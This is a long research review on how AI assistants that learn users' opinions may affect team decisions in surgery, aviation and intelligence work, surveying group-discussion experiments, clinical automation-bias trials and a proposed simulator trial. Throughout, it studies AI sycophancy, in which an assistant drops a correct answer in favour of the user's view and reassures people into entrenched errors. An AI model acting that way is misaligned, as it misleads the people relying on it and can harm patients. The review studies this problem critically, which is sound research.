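Assistants that lean toward their users' opinions cannot lead a whole team to the same view unless its members already share it. If a surgeon wants to go ahead and a nurse wants to wait, these assistants would tend to keep them apart, making them less likely to converge, though each might become more entrenched. If both already want to go ahead, their assistants would reinforce the agreement, and any error in the underlying model could push them further in the same direction.

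The nearest evidence on opinions comes from simulations. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played both the people and the assistants. Compared with groups that had no AI, an assistant told to disagree shifted the group's average opinion by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, or by 0.21 points when it also had a profile of the person. Agreeing assistants moved opinions less, but a profile increased their influence too. Profiles made no reliable difference when the assistant was neutral.

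Neutral assistants shifted opinion more in groups of similar people (0.12 points) than in mixed groups (0.07). They seem to have pulled like-minded groups back from extreme views. A team whose members already agree may therefore be the most open to its assistants' influence, whether good or bad. But the statements had no right answers, and simulated people may conform more than real ones, so these results are better treated as hypotheses.

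Tuning can also preserve variety in how people write. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows mathematically that writers who share one assistant can settle into a common style, while writers with personalized assistants can each keep their own. But variety in style is weak evidence of variety in substance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of code from programming contests, found that AI seems to have standardized coding style and small details, which programmers left to it, but not overall approaches, which they still chose themselves. The reverse could happen in a surgical team, which might get three differently worded answers that all contain the same wrong rule about blood thinners.

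Tuning assistants to each person's circumstances is more promising. In simulations of research communities by Fazelpour and colleagues, personalized advice preserved more useful variety than picking at random from several good recommendations. Random picks helped only when a problem divided into fairly separate parts. The researchers caution that real personalized systems would need institutions to record local knowledge that people often leave unwritten. In the hospital, that would include what the patient told the nurse. Kelley and colleagues also found that, among the best third of marketing plans, those written with personalized assistants were more creative, which suggests that tuning can counter sameness, at least in creative work.

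By the earlier arithmetic, if tuning to circumstances meant that the three members followed a common source in a quarter of cases instead of half, unanimous errors would fall from 10.4 to 5.6 percent. If tuning changed only the wording, they would stay at 10.4 percent. The members might also mistake three differently phrased answers for independent ones and treat their agreement as 98.5 percent reliable when it was 86 percent.

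A hospital could check for this by asking every member's assistant the same factual question and comparing the claims in the answers, ignoring differences in wording. If members also wrote sealed answers before meeting, the hospital could count how often they differ. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for when a team disagrees less often than independent judges would. If all cases were equally difficult, three independent members who are each right 80 percent of the time should disagree in 48 percent of cases, but with the common source they would disagree in only 24 percent.

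## What happens to discussion when AI joins a team?

Several experiments have put AI into group discussions among people. They differ in who could read the AI's messages, what information it had, and whether it was told to agree or object. In the experiment closest to a team with personalized assistants, each member had a private AI helper.

### A private helper for each member

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online, put them into 138 groups of three and asked each group to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw four attributes, and each member also saw two that nobody else did, which made the task a hidden profile. Each member's information favored a different candidate, so one member had reason to prefer the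 best candidate from the start.

A third of the groups had no AI. Another third had one AI that posted to the whole group. In the final third, each member had a private AI whose messages the others could not see. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate.

| | No AI | Private AI for each member | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct groups | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
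| Private facts about the best candidate that came up, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Members who saw a devil's advocate message | None | 56% | 76% |
| Members who saw a nudge to contribute | None | 22% | 59% |

When someone posted a message, a language model scored how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against the emerging choice. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, the model wrote that kind of message. A private helper had a list of the topics its member knew about, such as teaching or funding, but not the ratings, so it could not work out the answer. In the invented case, a helper like this would be told that the nurse had admitted the patient, but not what the patient had said to him. It might ask whether he had passed on everything from the admission, and he might then mention the tablet.

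The private helpers raised accuracy but did not clearly bring out more private facts. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 could easily be chance, and only the shared AI's 2.3 was significantly higher than the figure without AI. Members with private helpers were about half as likely to repeat facts that everyone already knew. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the helpers may have made people take facts that contradicted their first choice more seriously.

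Some of the improvement may have come from holdouts giving in to a correct majority, because a group counted as failing if two members found the best candidate and the third held out. Groups with either kind of AI sent nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing with a choice than groups without AI, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. In the operating room, the holdout could be the nurse, and he could be right. The researchers coded messages that agreed with a choice but had no category for messages that objected to one, so we can't tell from the results whether open disagreement fell.

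The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Groups with AI had 2.7 times the odds of success, but for either kind of AI the data are consistent with anything from 1.15 to 6.3 times. The researchers excluded 48 groups, most of them because someone never cast a final vote.

The private helper had no memory of its user and was instructed to challenge an early consensus, so it was nearly the opposite of the assistant people worry about.

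### One assistant each, or one for the whole team?

People may use AI more carefully when a colleague can see what they are doing. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students wrote code alone with an AI, in pairs with a personal AI each, and in pairs with one shared AI. The students relied less on the AI's code when they had a human partner, and least when the pair shared an AI. They said they used the AI more responsibly because they knew their partner could see how they used it.

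This small study covered reliance, responsibility and the sense of working with someone, but it did not measure whether partners disagreed or caught each other's errors. The students were also equals, and an audience could affect a junior team member differently. A shared assistant makes careless use visible, but it also exposes doubts that people aren't ready to voice. The nurse might never ask his assistant whether the surgeon had checked the blood thinner if she could read everything he typed.

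Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, compared shared and individual AI accounts on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 435 people, in 122 teams of three to five, to work without AI, with one ChatGPT account for the team, or with one for each member. The teams wrote a digital strategy for a retail chain and articles about job hunting for students. Judges who did not know which teams had used AI rated the work from one to ten.

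Teams without AI averaged 5.59 for overall quality, teams with one AI account 5.99 and teams with an account for each member 5.97. The extra accounts didn't raise the average, but they led more teams to do either very well or very badly. That spread matters in an operating room. If a score below 4 meant a plan that harms a patient, a team that alternated between 9 and 3 would harm every second patient, while a team that always scored 6 would have the same average and harm nobody.

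When every member had an account, teams in which one or two people wrote most of the prompts did better. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to lead the prompting. Larger teams, teams with higher IQ scores and teams whose members knew each other also seemed to benefit more from the extra accounts, though most of these results were statistically weak.

In the survey afterwards, teams with AI were more confident in their abilities and somewhat more satisfied, but they did not report sharing and discussing information more thoroughly. Their work was also slightly better, so some of that confidence was justified. But neither task had a right answer or a hidden error, so Li and colleagues could not tell whether the more confident teams would also have missed more errors.

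Teams can also struggle to combine what their members produce in private AI sessions. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, watched twelve AI researchers in three teams try to produce a scientific paper in 100 minutes with whichever AI tools they liked. One team complained that a summary Claude wrote was full of unexplained abbreviations that the other members couldn't follow. Another wrote that AI was a multiplier "for personal work not team work." One team decided, a third of the way through, to design its experiment without AI.

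Silent observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one result as it was and changed five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. People may have used the AI's output without telling anyone, or the observers may have been unable to keep up. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of private AI sessions from those of a tight deadline. Its most useful suggestion for an operating room is that colleagues cannot question reasoning they never see. If the surgeon arrives with a polished case for going ahead, the anesthetist can't tell which objections the surgeon asked her AI assistant about and which never came up.

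Having people talk first and bring in the AI afterwards has not been a reliable remedy. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap. Some pairs discussed a task aloud and then had Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale. Uneven dropout and a grading method sensitive to length could explain part of that gap.

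### When the AI takes part in the conversation

An AI can also join a discussion as a participant whose messages everyone reads. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, gave 33 student teams at the University of California, Irvine, 18 minutes to discuss by text a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. Seventeen teams had three students, and sixteen had two students and an AI with a fixed personality.

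In the student teams that included an AI, the AI talked the most, but its messages contained the least new information. Students in those teams responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status than students in the all-human teams. The more an AI dominated the conversation, the less valued the students felt.

These results concern conversation and mood, and the study had no strong measure of decision quality. The mixed teams also had one fewer person, which alone could change how much the students responded to each other. The AI was a small, cheap model restricted to very short messages, and a better one might have contributed more.

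*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) found that an AI teammate built on GPT-4 often took over guiding and planning a group's decisions. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), which used a task with piloting roles, people talked less often and more briefly when one crew member was an AI, and the AI talked more than they did. Talking less gives a crew fewer chances to mention a problem such as low fuel, though nothing is lost if they only cut chatter.

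### A supportive teammate and a contrarian one

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of an AI's attitude toward its teammates. They placed 905 people in 572 groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AIs. A supportive AI encouraged people and helped them agree, while a contrarian one questioned assumptions and argued against the emerging consensus. The groups spent ten minutes on an ethical dilemma, a movie plot or a survival problem, which involved ranking salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash in the snow. Only the survival problem had an expert answer to compare with.

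Participants recognized an AI teammate as an AI only 31 percent of the time, and they mistook a human for an AI almost as often. The AI's attitude still affected them. The table compares groups of two people and one AI with groups of three people, in standard deviations:

| AI teammate | Psychological safety | Quality of discussion, as rated by observers | Individual improvement on the survival problem |
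|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | No clear change | +0.59 | No clear change |
| Contrarian | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.85 |

People who had talked with a contrarian AI felt less safe speaking up, and observers thought their discussions were worse. But on the one problem that had an expert answer, they improved more than people in all-human groups. A hospital that judged its meetings by how safe people felt or how good the discussion looked would choose the supportive AI, and might lose some accuracy.

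The ratings of discussion quality call for some caution. Observers scored how well groups shared ideas, engaged with each other and built toward a joint conclusion, so a group that reached a better answer through disagreement could lose points. The observers also rated transcripts that included the AI's messages, so its negative tone may have lowered the scores directly.

The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. People who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups, but people who worked with two contrarian AIs did not clearly do so. If being challenged helped, it is odd that a second challenger removed the benefit. Researchers have used versions of this survival exercise for decades, so the model may have learned the expert ranking in training, and the contrarian AI may simply have had more occasion to bring it up.

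A ten-minute discussion among strangers also can't show what happens to a team that meets every day. A nurse who feels less safe after an AI has attacked his reasoning in front of the surgeon may say less the next morning, and the team would then lose more than it gained. A personalized assistant would avoid this problem because it talks to him in private. But if it behaved like the supportive AI, it might not make him more accurate. Yan and colleagues found a clear improvement on the survival problem among people who had worked with two supportive AIs, but not among those who had worked with one.

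### What specialists lose when AI fills their gaps

The largest experiment with professionals took place at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that 791 employees worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. Córdova and colleagues note that pairs with AI did not do significantly better than pairs without it.

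Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, people from both backgrounds produced more balanced proposals. This is a clear benefit for product development, since a marketer can see some of what an engineer would see. But specialists also catch errors because they look at different things. If an anesthetist and a surgeon bring the same balanced plan to a meeting, they have less to argue about, and anything the AI left out may be missing from both plans. The shift in proposals comes close to convergence, though the experiment did not measure the opinions behind them.

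Employees who used AI also reported more excitement and less frustration. The experiment did not measure dissent, and when a team is proposing a new detergent, no hidden fact makes one proposal dangerous. In the experiment, AI improved the ideas people generated more than their choice among them. Catching an error in a plan is more like choosing an idea than generating one, so the benefit might not carry over to the operating room.

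### An AI that has only one member's facts

An assistant that works from one person's information lacks the facts that person lacks. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) tested this with the pilot-selection task that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had used. The 81 teams of students in Germany talked face to face, some with a chatbot called Alex open on a laptop that everyone could see. In one version, Alex had all 40 facts about the candidates. In another, Alex replaced the third team member and had only the facts that person would have received.

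| Team | Private facts that came up | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 39% | 28.0% (7 of 25) |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 79% | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Two people and an AI with one member's facts | 58% | 28.6% (8 of 28) |

An AI with every relevant fact helped a great deal, but the teams in the last row more closely resemble the hospital case, where only the nurse heard about the tablet. Those teams chose no better than teams without AI, even though far more private facts came up in their discussions. In all eight teams that succeeded, at least one of the two people had favored the best candidate before the discussion.

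The chatbot in these teams recommended a wrong candidate because the incomplete facts it had favored that candidate. Teams sensibly rejected its recommendation more often than they accepted it, but they also seem to have made little use of the correct facts it supplied. The recordings suggest that people distrusted those facts because nobody else in the room could confirm them, just as nobody can confirm what the nurse heard. Most teams lost faith in the chatbot and chose a candidate whom at least one person on the team had preferred at the start.

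The comparison is imperfect because teams with the partly informed chatbot had two people instead of three, and so one fewer person who might have started with the right answer. The model was also GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current ones. A better model might have produced a warning that its facts were incomplete and a request for the others.

The results also suggest that teams need more than increased sharing to make better decisions. The partly informed chatbot brought out more private facts without improving decisions, while Córdova and colleagues' private helpers improved decisions without clearly bringing out more facts. Judging the two by disclosure alone would have wrongly favored the chatbot.

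### The arm that no experiment has included

None of these experiments appears to have counted how often members spoke against the choice their group favored. They measured other things that bear on the question:

| Experiment | Who could see the AI's messages | Information shared | Accuracy or quality | Mood and attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | One member or the group | Counted | Right answer | Ratings of the AI |
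| Daryanto and colleagues | One partner or both | Not measured | Not measured | Responsibility, social presence |
| Li and colleagues | One member or the team | Self-reported | Judges' ratings | Confidence, satisfaction |
| Sankaran and Banerjee | Mostly one member | Observed | Not measured | Comments |
| Nixon and colleagues | Everyone | New content in messages | No strong measure | Belonging, status |
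| Yan and colleagues | Everyone | Rated by observers | Right answer in one task | Psychological safety |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Individual or pair | Not measured | Evaluators' ratings | Emotions |
| Zercher and colleagues | Everyone | Counted | Right answer | Trust in the AI |

The missing arm is a team in which each member privately consults an assistant that has learned that member's opinions and has no instruction to challenge them. A trial could supply it with surgical teams in a simulator, where a missed error would harm nobody. For a few weeks beforehand, every member would use the same assistant for routine questions and practice cases, so that it built up a real history, as the chatbot in Jain and colleagues' study did. The researchers would then randomly assign each team to one of four conditions:

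| Condition | What each member has before the meeting |
|---|---|
| Opinions | An assistant that uses the member's role, style and opinions |
| Role and style | The same assistant with the opinions removed from its records |
| No memory | The same assistant with only the current question |
| No AI | The same amount of time alone with the case notes |

Comparing the first two conditions would show what the opinions add. Comparing the first and last would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to allow these assistants at all. Members would not need to know which assistant they had. Many probably couldn't tell, since most people with a generic assistant in Kelley and colleagues' marketing experiment thought it had adapted to them.

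Each team would work through twelve cases. In six, the plan would contain a serious error that only one member had the information to notice. In the other six, the plan would be sound, and one member would learn something that looked worrying but was harmless. Without the sound cases, a team that canceled every operation would get a perfect score. The researchers would also vary who received the crucial fact, because an assistant might affect a nurse challenging a surgeon differently from a surgeon overruling a nurse.

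Members would write sealed answers before consulting the assistant, after consulting it and after the meeting, which the researchers would record. For each error that the informed member noticed at first, the researchers could then check whether the member still had doubts after the evening with the assistant, whether the member voiced them in the meeting, and whether the team acted on them. If members kept 80 percent of their doubts and voiced 70 percent of those, and teams acted on 80 percent of the doubts they heard, teams would correct 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, of the errors.

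If any one of these rates fell by a quarter, teams would correct only about 34 percent of errors. The remedy would depend on which rate had fallen, but the total would not show which one it was. If fewer doubts survived, the assistants would be talking people out of them, and if all three assistants gave the same wrong answer, that would point to convergence. If members voiced fewer of their doubts, the problem would be withholding. If colleagues dismissed voiced doubts more often, the likely cause would be entrenchment.

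Writing sealed answers could change what people do, since someone who has just written down a doubt may be more likely to mention it. The researchers could check for this by having some teams skip the sealed answers.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose teams without AI caught 60 percent of the errors and teams with opinion-fitted assistants caught 45 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 flawed cases in each condition if every case came from a different team. If each team reviewed six flawed cases, and results from the same team had a correlation of 0.2, they would need about 57 teams in each condition. With four conditions and three people per team, the trial would need 228 teams and 684 professionals. That is fewer people than took part in the Procter & Gamble study, but surgeons would be harder to recruit than product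 developers.

A cheaper first version could extend Córdova and colleagues' experiment, in which participants recorded a first choice before the discussion. Researchers could give each member's choice to that member's private AI, remove the AI's instructions to summarize, nudge and object, and let members chat with it for a few minutes before meeting the others. If these groups chose correctly 15 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, about 85 groups in each condition would probably be enough to detect the drop. The volunteers would still be strangers choosing a professor, so the experiment would not test whether team members would contradict a surgeon.

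## What is known about AI advice in medicine, aviation and intelligence work?

Some of the AI assistants that clinicians use already retain information about individual users. In aviation, companies are still testing cockpit assistants in simulators, and for intelligence work the argument is based mostly on how analysts do their jobs. The best experiments on professionals come from medicine. These experiments tested physicians one at a time, so they show how bad advice affects a physician's judgment but not what the physician then says to a team.

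### What clinicians use and what it remembers

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81 percent of surveyed physicians used AI at work in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. They mostly used it to summarize medical research and write up care. *AMA*, from the news site Fierce Healthcare, reports that only 39 percent used it for summaries of research and standards of care. Many physicians who use AI may therefore never ask it whether to go ahead with an operation.

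OpenAI offers two medical versions of its chatbot, and they treat memory differently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version with memory, which individual clinicians in the United States can use during care to look up evidence or reason through possible diagnoses. Physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists can sign up. In the invented case, the surgeon would qualify, but the nurse would qualify only if he were a nurse practitioner.

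The version for whole hospitals can read patients' charts if the hospital connects it to Epic, an electronic record system. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, this version's improved memory feature is off by default, and the company's health-privacy agreement does not cover it. The individual version remembers how much the surgeon dislikes cancelling but cannot use the Epic connection. This separation of memory from charts seems to come from privacy rules and not from worry about sycophancy, so a hospital could combine the two in its own version by turning improved memory on.

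Other companies are moving toward more memory. In June 2026, Doximity's *User Memories* (2026) announced that the company's assistant for clinicians would start to remember their "context and preferences" between conversations, beginning with some users. The announcement does not distinguish a preference for short answers from a preference for operating early. OpenEvidence, whose medical AI answers clinical questions, lets clinicians write reusable instructions. An executive said these encode clinicians' "personal styles and mental models," and a mental model is closer to an opinion than a style is.

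Microsoft's *Configure your settings* describes a narrower kind of personalization in Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes from recorded conversations with patients and stores the clinician's preferred wording, templates and date format. The tool therefore has little opportunity to favor one side in a disagreement.

Clinicians can also consult an assistant just before an operation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature, expands hospital footprint with Cedars-Sinai tie-up* cites no trial, but in it OpenEvidence executives say physicians can talk to the tool on rounds or in the corridor outside an operating room. A surgeon could therefore get one more reassurance a minute before the team's last chance to object.

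### Physicians who received wrong advice

The most direct trial of faulty AI advice took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

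NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes two groups of physicians, one offered error-free AI advice and the other offered flawed advice. About 70 percent of each group chose to consult the AI. The group offered error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 73.3 percent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing out on help, rather than from AI worsening the conclusions they would have reached alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped even though it did not make physicians immune.

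The size of the gap also depends on how often the advice was wrong. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, physicians scored about 28 points lower on each of them. An assistant that made such errors in one case out of 20, instead of in half of them, would lower the average score by only about 1.4 points, but each error would still be serious for the patient.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy below baseline.

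Experience protects people somewhat from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
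|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bad suggestions still led the very experienced radiologists to misread more than a third of their mammograms, though a real product with a known record of errors might have persuaded them less. The pattern is still worrying for a team whose members all get the same wrong answer. Junior members would tend to lose their doubts first, and senior members may be the least likely to have heard about a stray tablet. The protection that experience gives could also weaken over time. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88 percent of physicians were concerned about losing skills, particularly those with ten years of practice or less.

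### When the wrong answer comes with a source

In a randomized study described in *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations, which a hospital might hope would help staff catch an assistant's mistakes, did not remove the effect.

Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

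Overall, the AI helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows what happened when only one of the two, physician or AI, had started with the right answer:

| | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
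| AI wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to follow the AI when a source seemed to support it, whether or not the AI was right. The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, a nurse with a vague doubt about a tablet would probably find it hard to keep that doubt when the AI cites a guideline with a title and a date.

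In the same experiment, physicians rejected the AI's correct advice in 36 percent of the cases where they had been wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes an earlier randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

Studies closer to routine work report less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a randomized trial of AI help for pathologists, reports that accuracy fell after AI help in 0.6 percent of observations and that pathologists adopted an AI error, under the study's strict definition, in only 0.2 percent. These percentages include all the observations in which the AI was right, so they do not show how often pathologists followed it when it was wrong. Measured the same way, physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study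 abandoned a right answer in only 3 percent of all decisions, but they abandoned 35 percent of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which some physicians received reports from a chatbot. A computer classifier did barely better than chance at telling their clinical notes from those of physicians without the reports. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the reports wholesale, but the comparison could still miss a few patients for whom the chatbot changed an important decision.

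The timing of AI advice may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and also reports signs of overreliance. Physicians who get suggestions that early may never form their own answer to defend.

### Deferring to a machine and being agreed with

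All these experiments tested deference, in which a person adopts a machine's judgment over their own. The researchers in Pakistan chose the errors without knowing what each physician believed. Sycophancy is the opposite of deference, because the machine replaces its correct answer with the person's.

When team members all defer to the same wrong answer, they converge on it, while assistants that each agree with their own user are more likely to entrench members in their existing views. Comparing members' private answers before and after they use the assistants would show which had happened, since deference changes those answers and agreement mostly does not.

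Both can happen in the same conversation. In the invented case, the assistant goes along with the nurse's admiration for the surgeon and concludes that she will have checked. If the nurse accepts that conclusion, he is deferring to an answer that came from his own opinion of her.

Chanda and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of the harm an AI's agreement might do. In 44 decisions, the physician and the AI were both wrong at the start, and the physicians corrected none of them. The AI did not have the physicians' answers, so it was not being sycophantic, and its wrong answer may have differed from theirs. But a sycophantic assistant would create more cases in which both are wrong, and a physician has little reason to check an AI's sources when it confirms her answer. Training staff to distrust AI that contradicts them would not help with this.

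There is less evidence on how medical sycophancy works in the models. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases, presented by simulated patients. All six models were much less accurate in their diagnoses when the patients voiced biased beliefs about their illness. Switching from a single written question to a conversation with an unbiased patient changed accuracy by no more than six points, so the conversational format alone was not the main problem.

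Unlike a patient who insists that a symptom is harmless, a surgeon who makes a mistaken request for a note clearing a patient for anesthesia has professional authority. Joswin and colleagues found that wrong hints from a board-certified physician misled small models far more than the same hints from a first-year student, which suggests that the surgeon's request could be harder for a model to refuse. But that experiment used exam questions, and a model may respond differently to a request for a document than to a hint about an answer.

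### Systems that watch the whole team

Some researchers are building systems that observe a team instead of advising one member. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the OR Black Box, which records sound, video and physiological data during surgery. People who reviewed its recordings by hand found a median of 20 errors per operation. The paper also covers the StOP? briefing, in which the surgeon pauses to summarize progress, explain the next steps and bring out concerns. Studies have linked these briefings to better communication, and AI can now detect them in recordings. A hospital could use this to check whether surgeons hold the briefings, but the check would also count briefings in which nobody felt able to object.

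A system's effect on dissent depends heavily on what its designers want to improve. In *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs*, De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict whether an operation would be slow, medium or fast. The model represents each team member as a point in a network and adds a new copy of the network every 15 seconds. When someone speaks, lines connect that person to everyone else in the room. The model also receives the tone and loudness of voices, people's movements, their roles and the tools they handle.

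The researchers tested it on 14 simulated knee replacements. It scored 70.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives the three speeds equal weight, compared with 60.5 for the simplest alternative. This is a very early result, since only two operations were slow and only two were fast.

The model can also search for changes that would make an operation faster, such as removing conversations. De Luca and colleagues observed that operations often slowed down when surgeons with a democratic style talked to people who were not directly involved in that part of the procedure. Surgeons who led autocratically and avoided unnecessary talk tended to be faster. Speed has some value for patients, because longer operations are associated with more complications. But the nurse's remark about the tablet is also a conversation with someone who is not holding an instrument. The model does not process the words,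 so it could not distinguish his warning from small talk, and it would count a postponed operation as no operation.

Judging teamwork directly seems more promising. In *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (De Luca, Longa and Passerini, 2026), three people independently watched six-minute clips of clinical staff operating on a dummy patient. They rated communication, coordination, cooperation, leadership and team monitoring, and noted which event had most harmed the teamwork. Communication scored 4 or 5, the highest scores given on the 0-to-6 scale, in 63 percent of clips. Team monitoring, which means keeping track of each other and of what is going on, did worst, scoring 1 or 2 in 47 percent. Teams can apparently communicate well without monitoring themselves closely. Training a system on such ratings would at least not teach it to treat every remark as a delay.

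Another system, Socratic, acts as a coach during the task. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 60 people, who each worked online with a simulated robot. In one task the pair had to carry heavy boxes to a truck together, and in the other they rescued flood victims. The partners could not communicate and saw only part of the scene, while the coach had a full view and estimated where each partner was heading. If their plans clashed and the likely gain from stepping in was large enough, the coach paused the task and recommended the best plan.

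With the coach, the average score in the box task rose from 78.6 to 90.8, and the average number of victims rescued in the flood task rose from 5.3 to 6.1 out of seven. The coach stepped in only about four times per round in the box task and twice in the flood task.

These results are good for a team that needs to agree on which box to lift, but they do not carry over easily to a team that needs to notice a mistake. Socratic could recommend the best plan because it had all the relevant information, whereas a camera in an operating room would not capture what the patient told the nurse on admission. A coach that looks for clashing plans might treat a nurse's hesitation over a tablet as a departure from the team's plan that needs correcting.

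### How much room a personal assistant has in each setting

In surgery, an assistant has the greatest opportunity to influence team members before the operation, when they are apart and have time for a long private conversation with it. Once the team is together, the surgical checklist can bring out a doubt that a member has kept quiet, but not one that an assistant has already talked that member out of. A procedure that requires members to state a fact, such as when the patient last took his blood thinner and who confirmed it, would work better here, because they can answer without feeling any doubt.

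Pilots in flight have less time and more shared information. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the industry is exploring AI assistance for aircrew. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots tried an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing in a simulator in autumn 2025. The trial's questions included how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it and how it affects their workload. An assistant built into an aircraft would probably give both pilots the same information, so the main danger would be both pilots accepting the same error, rather than private assistants assuring each pilot that they were right.

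Regulation also limits what such tools can change. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply its general AI rules to particular parts of aviation. European rules also require two pilots on all jet airliners. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps during the cruise, but EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two in current cockpits. Its main concerns included cross-checks between pilots, and it expects the benefit of new cockpit technology to be demonstrated with two pilots first.

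The international pilots' federation IFALPA goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Pilots' associations have an interest in protecting jobs, but the simulator work gives their argument some support. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found that crews struggled to work as a team again when a problem ended a single-pilot period early. The researchers had given them no procedure for briefing the pilot who had been resting, so a good one might reduce the difficulty.

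Single-pilot cruising would give a personal assistant much more influence than it could have today. Under the proposals, one pilot would be on duty alone for two to two and a half hours while the other rested. If the pilot on duty spent that time discussing a fuel problem with an agreeable assistant, that pilot would already have settled on an explanation when the other woke up. When both pilots are awake, the second can question the first explanation before the first pilot settles on it.

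Of the three fields, intelligence work may give a personal assistant the most opportunity to influence judgments, although the evidence for this is the weakest. An analyst can spend weeks on one judgment and could consult an assistant while reading reports, choosing which to trust, drafting and answering reviewers. At each step, the analyst could defer a little to the assistant, or the assistant could agree a little too readily with the analyst. An assistant with memory could also carry a tentative hypothesis from last month into this month's draft as background. Analysts made a similar error without AI when they misjudged Iraq's weapons, turning a suspicion into a presumption.

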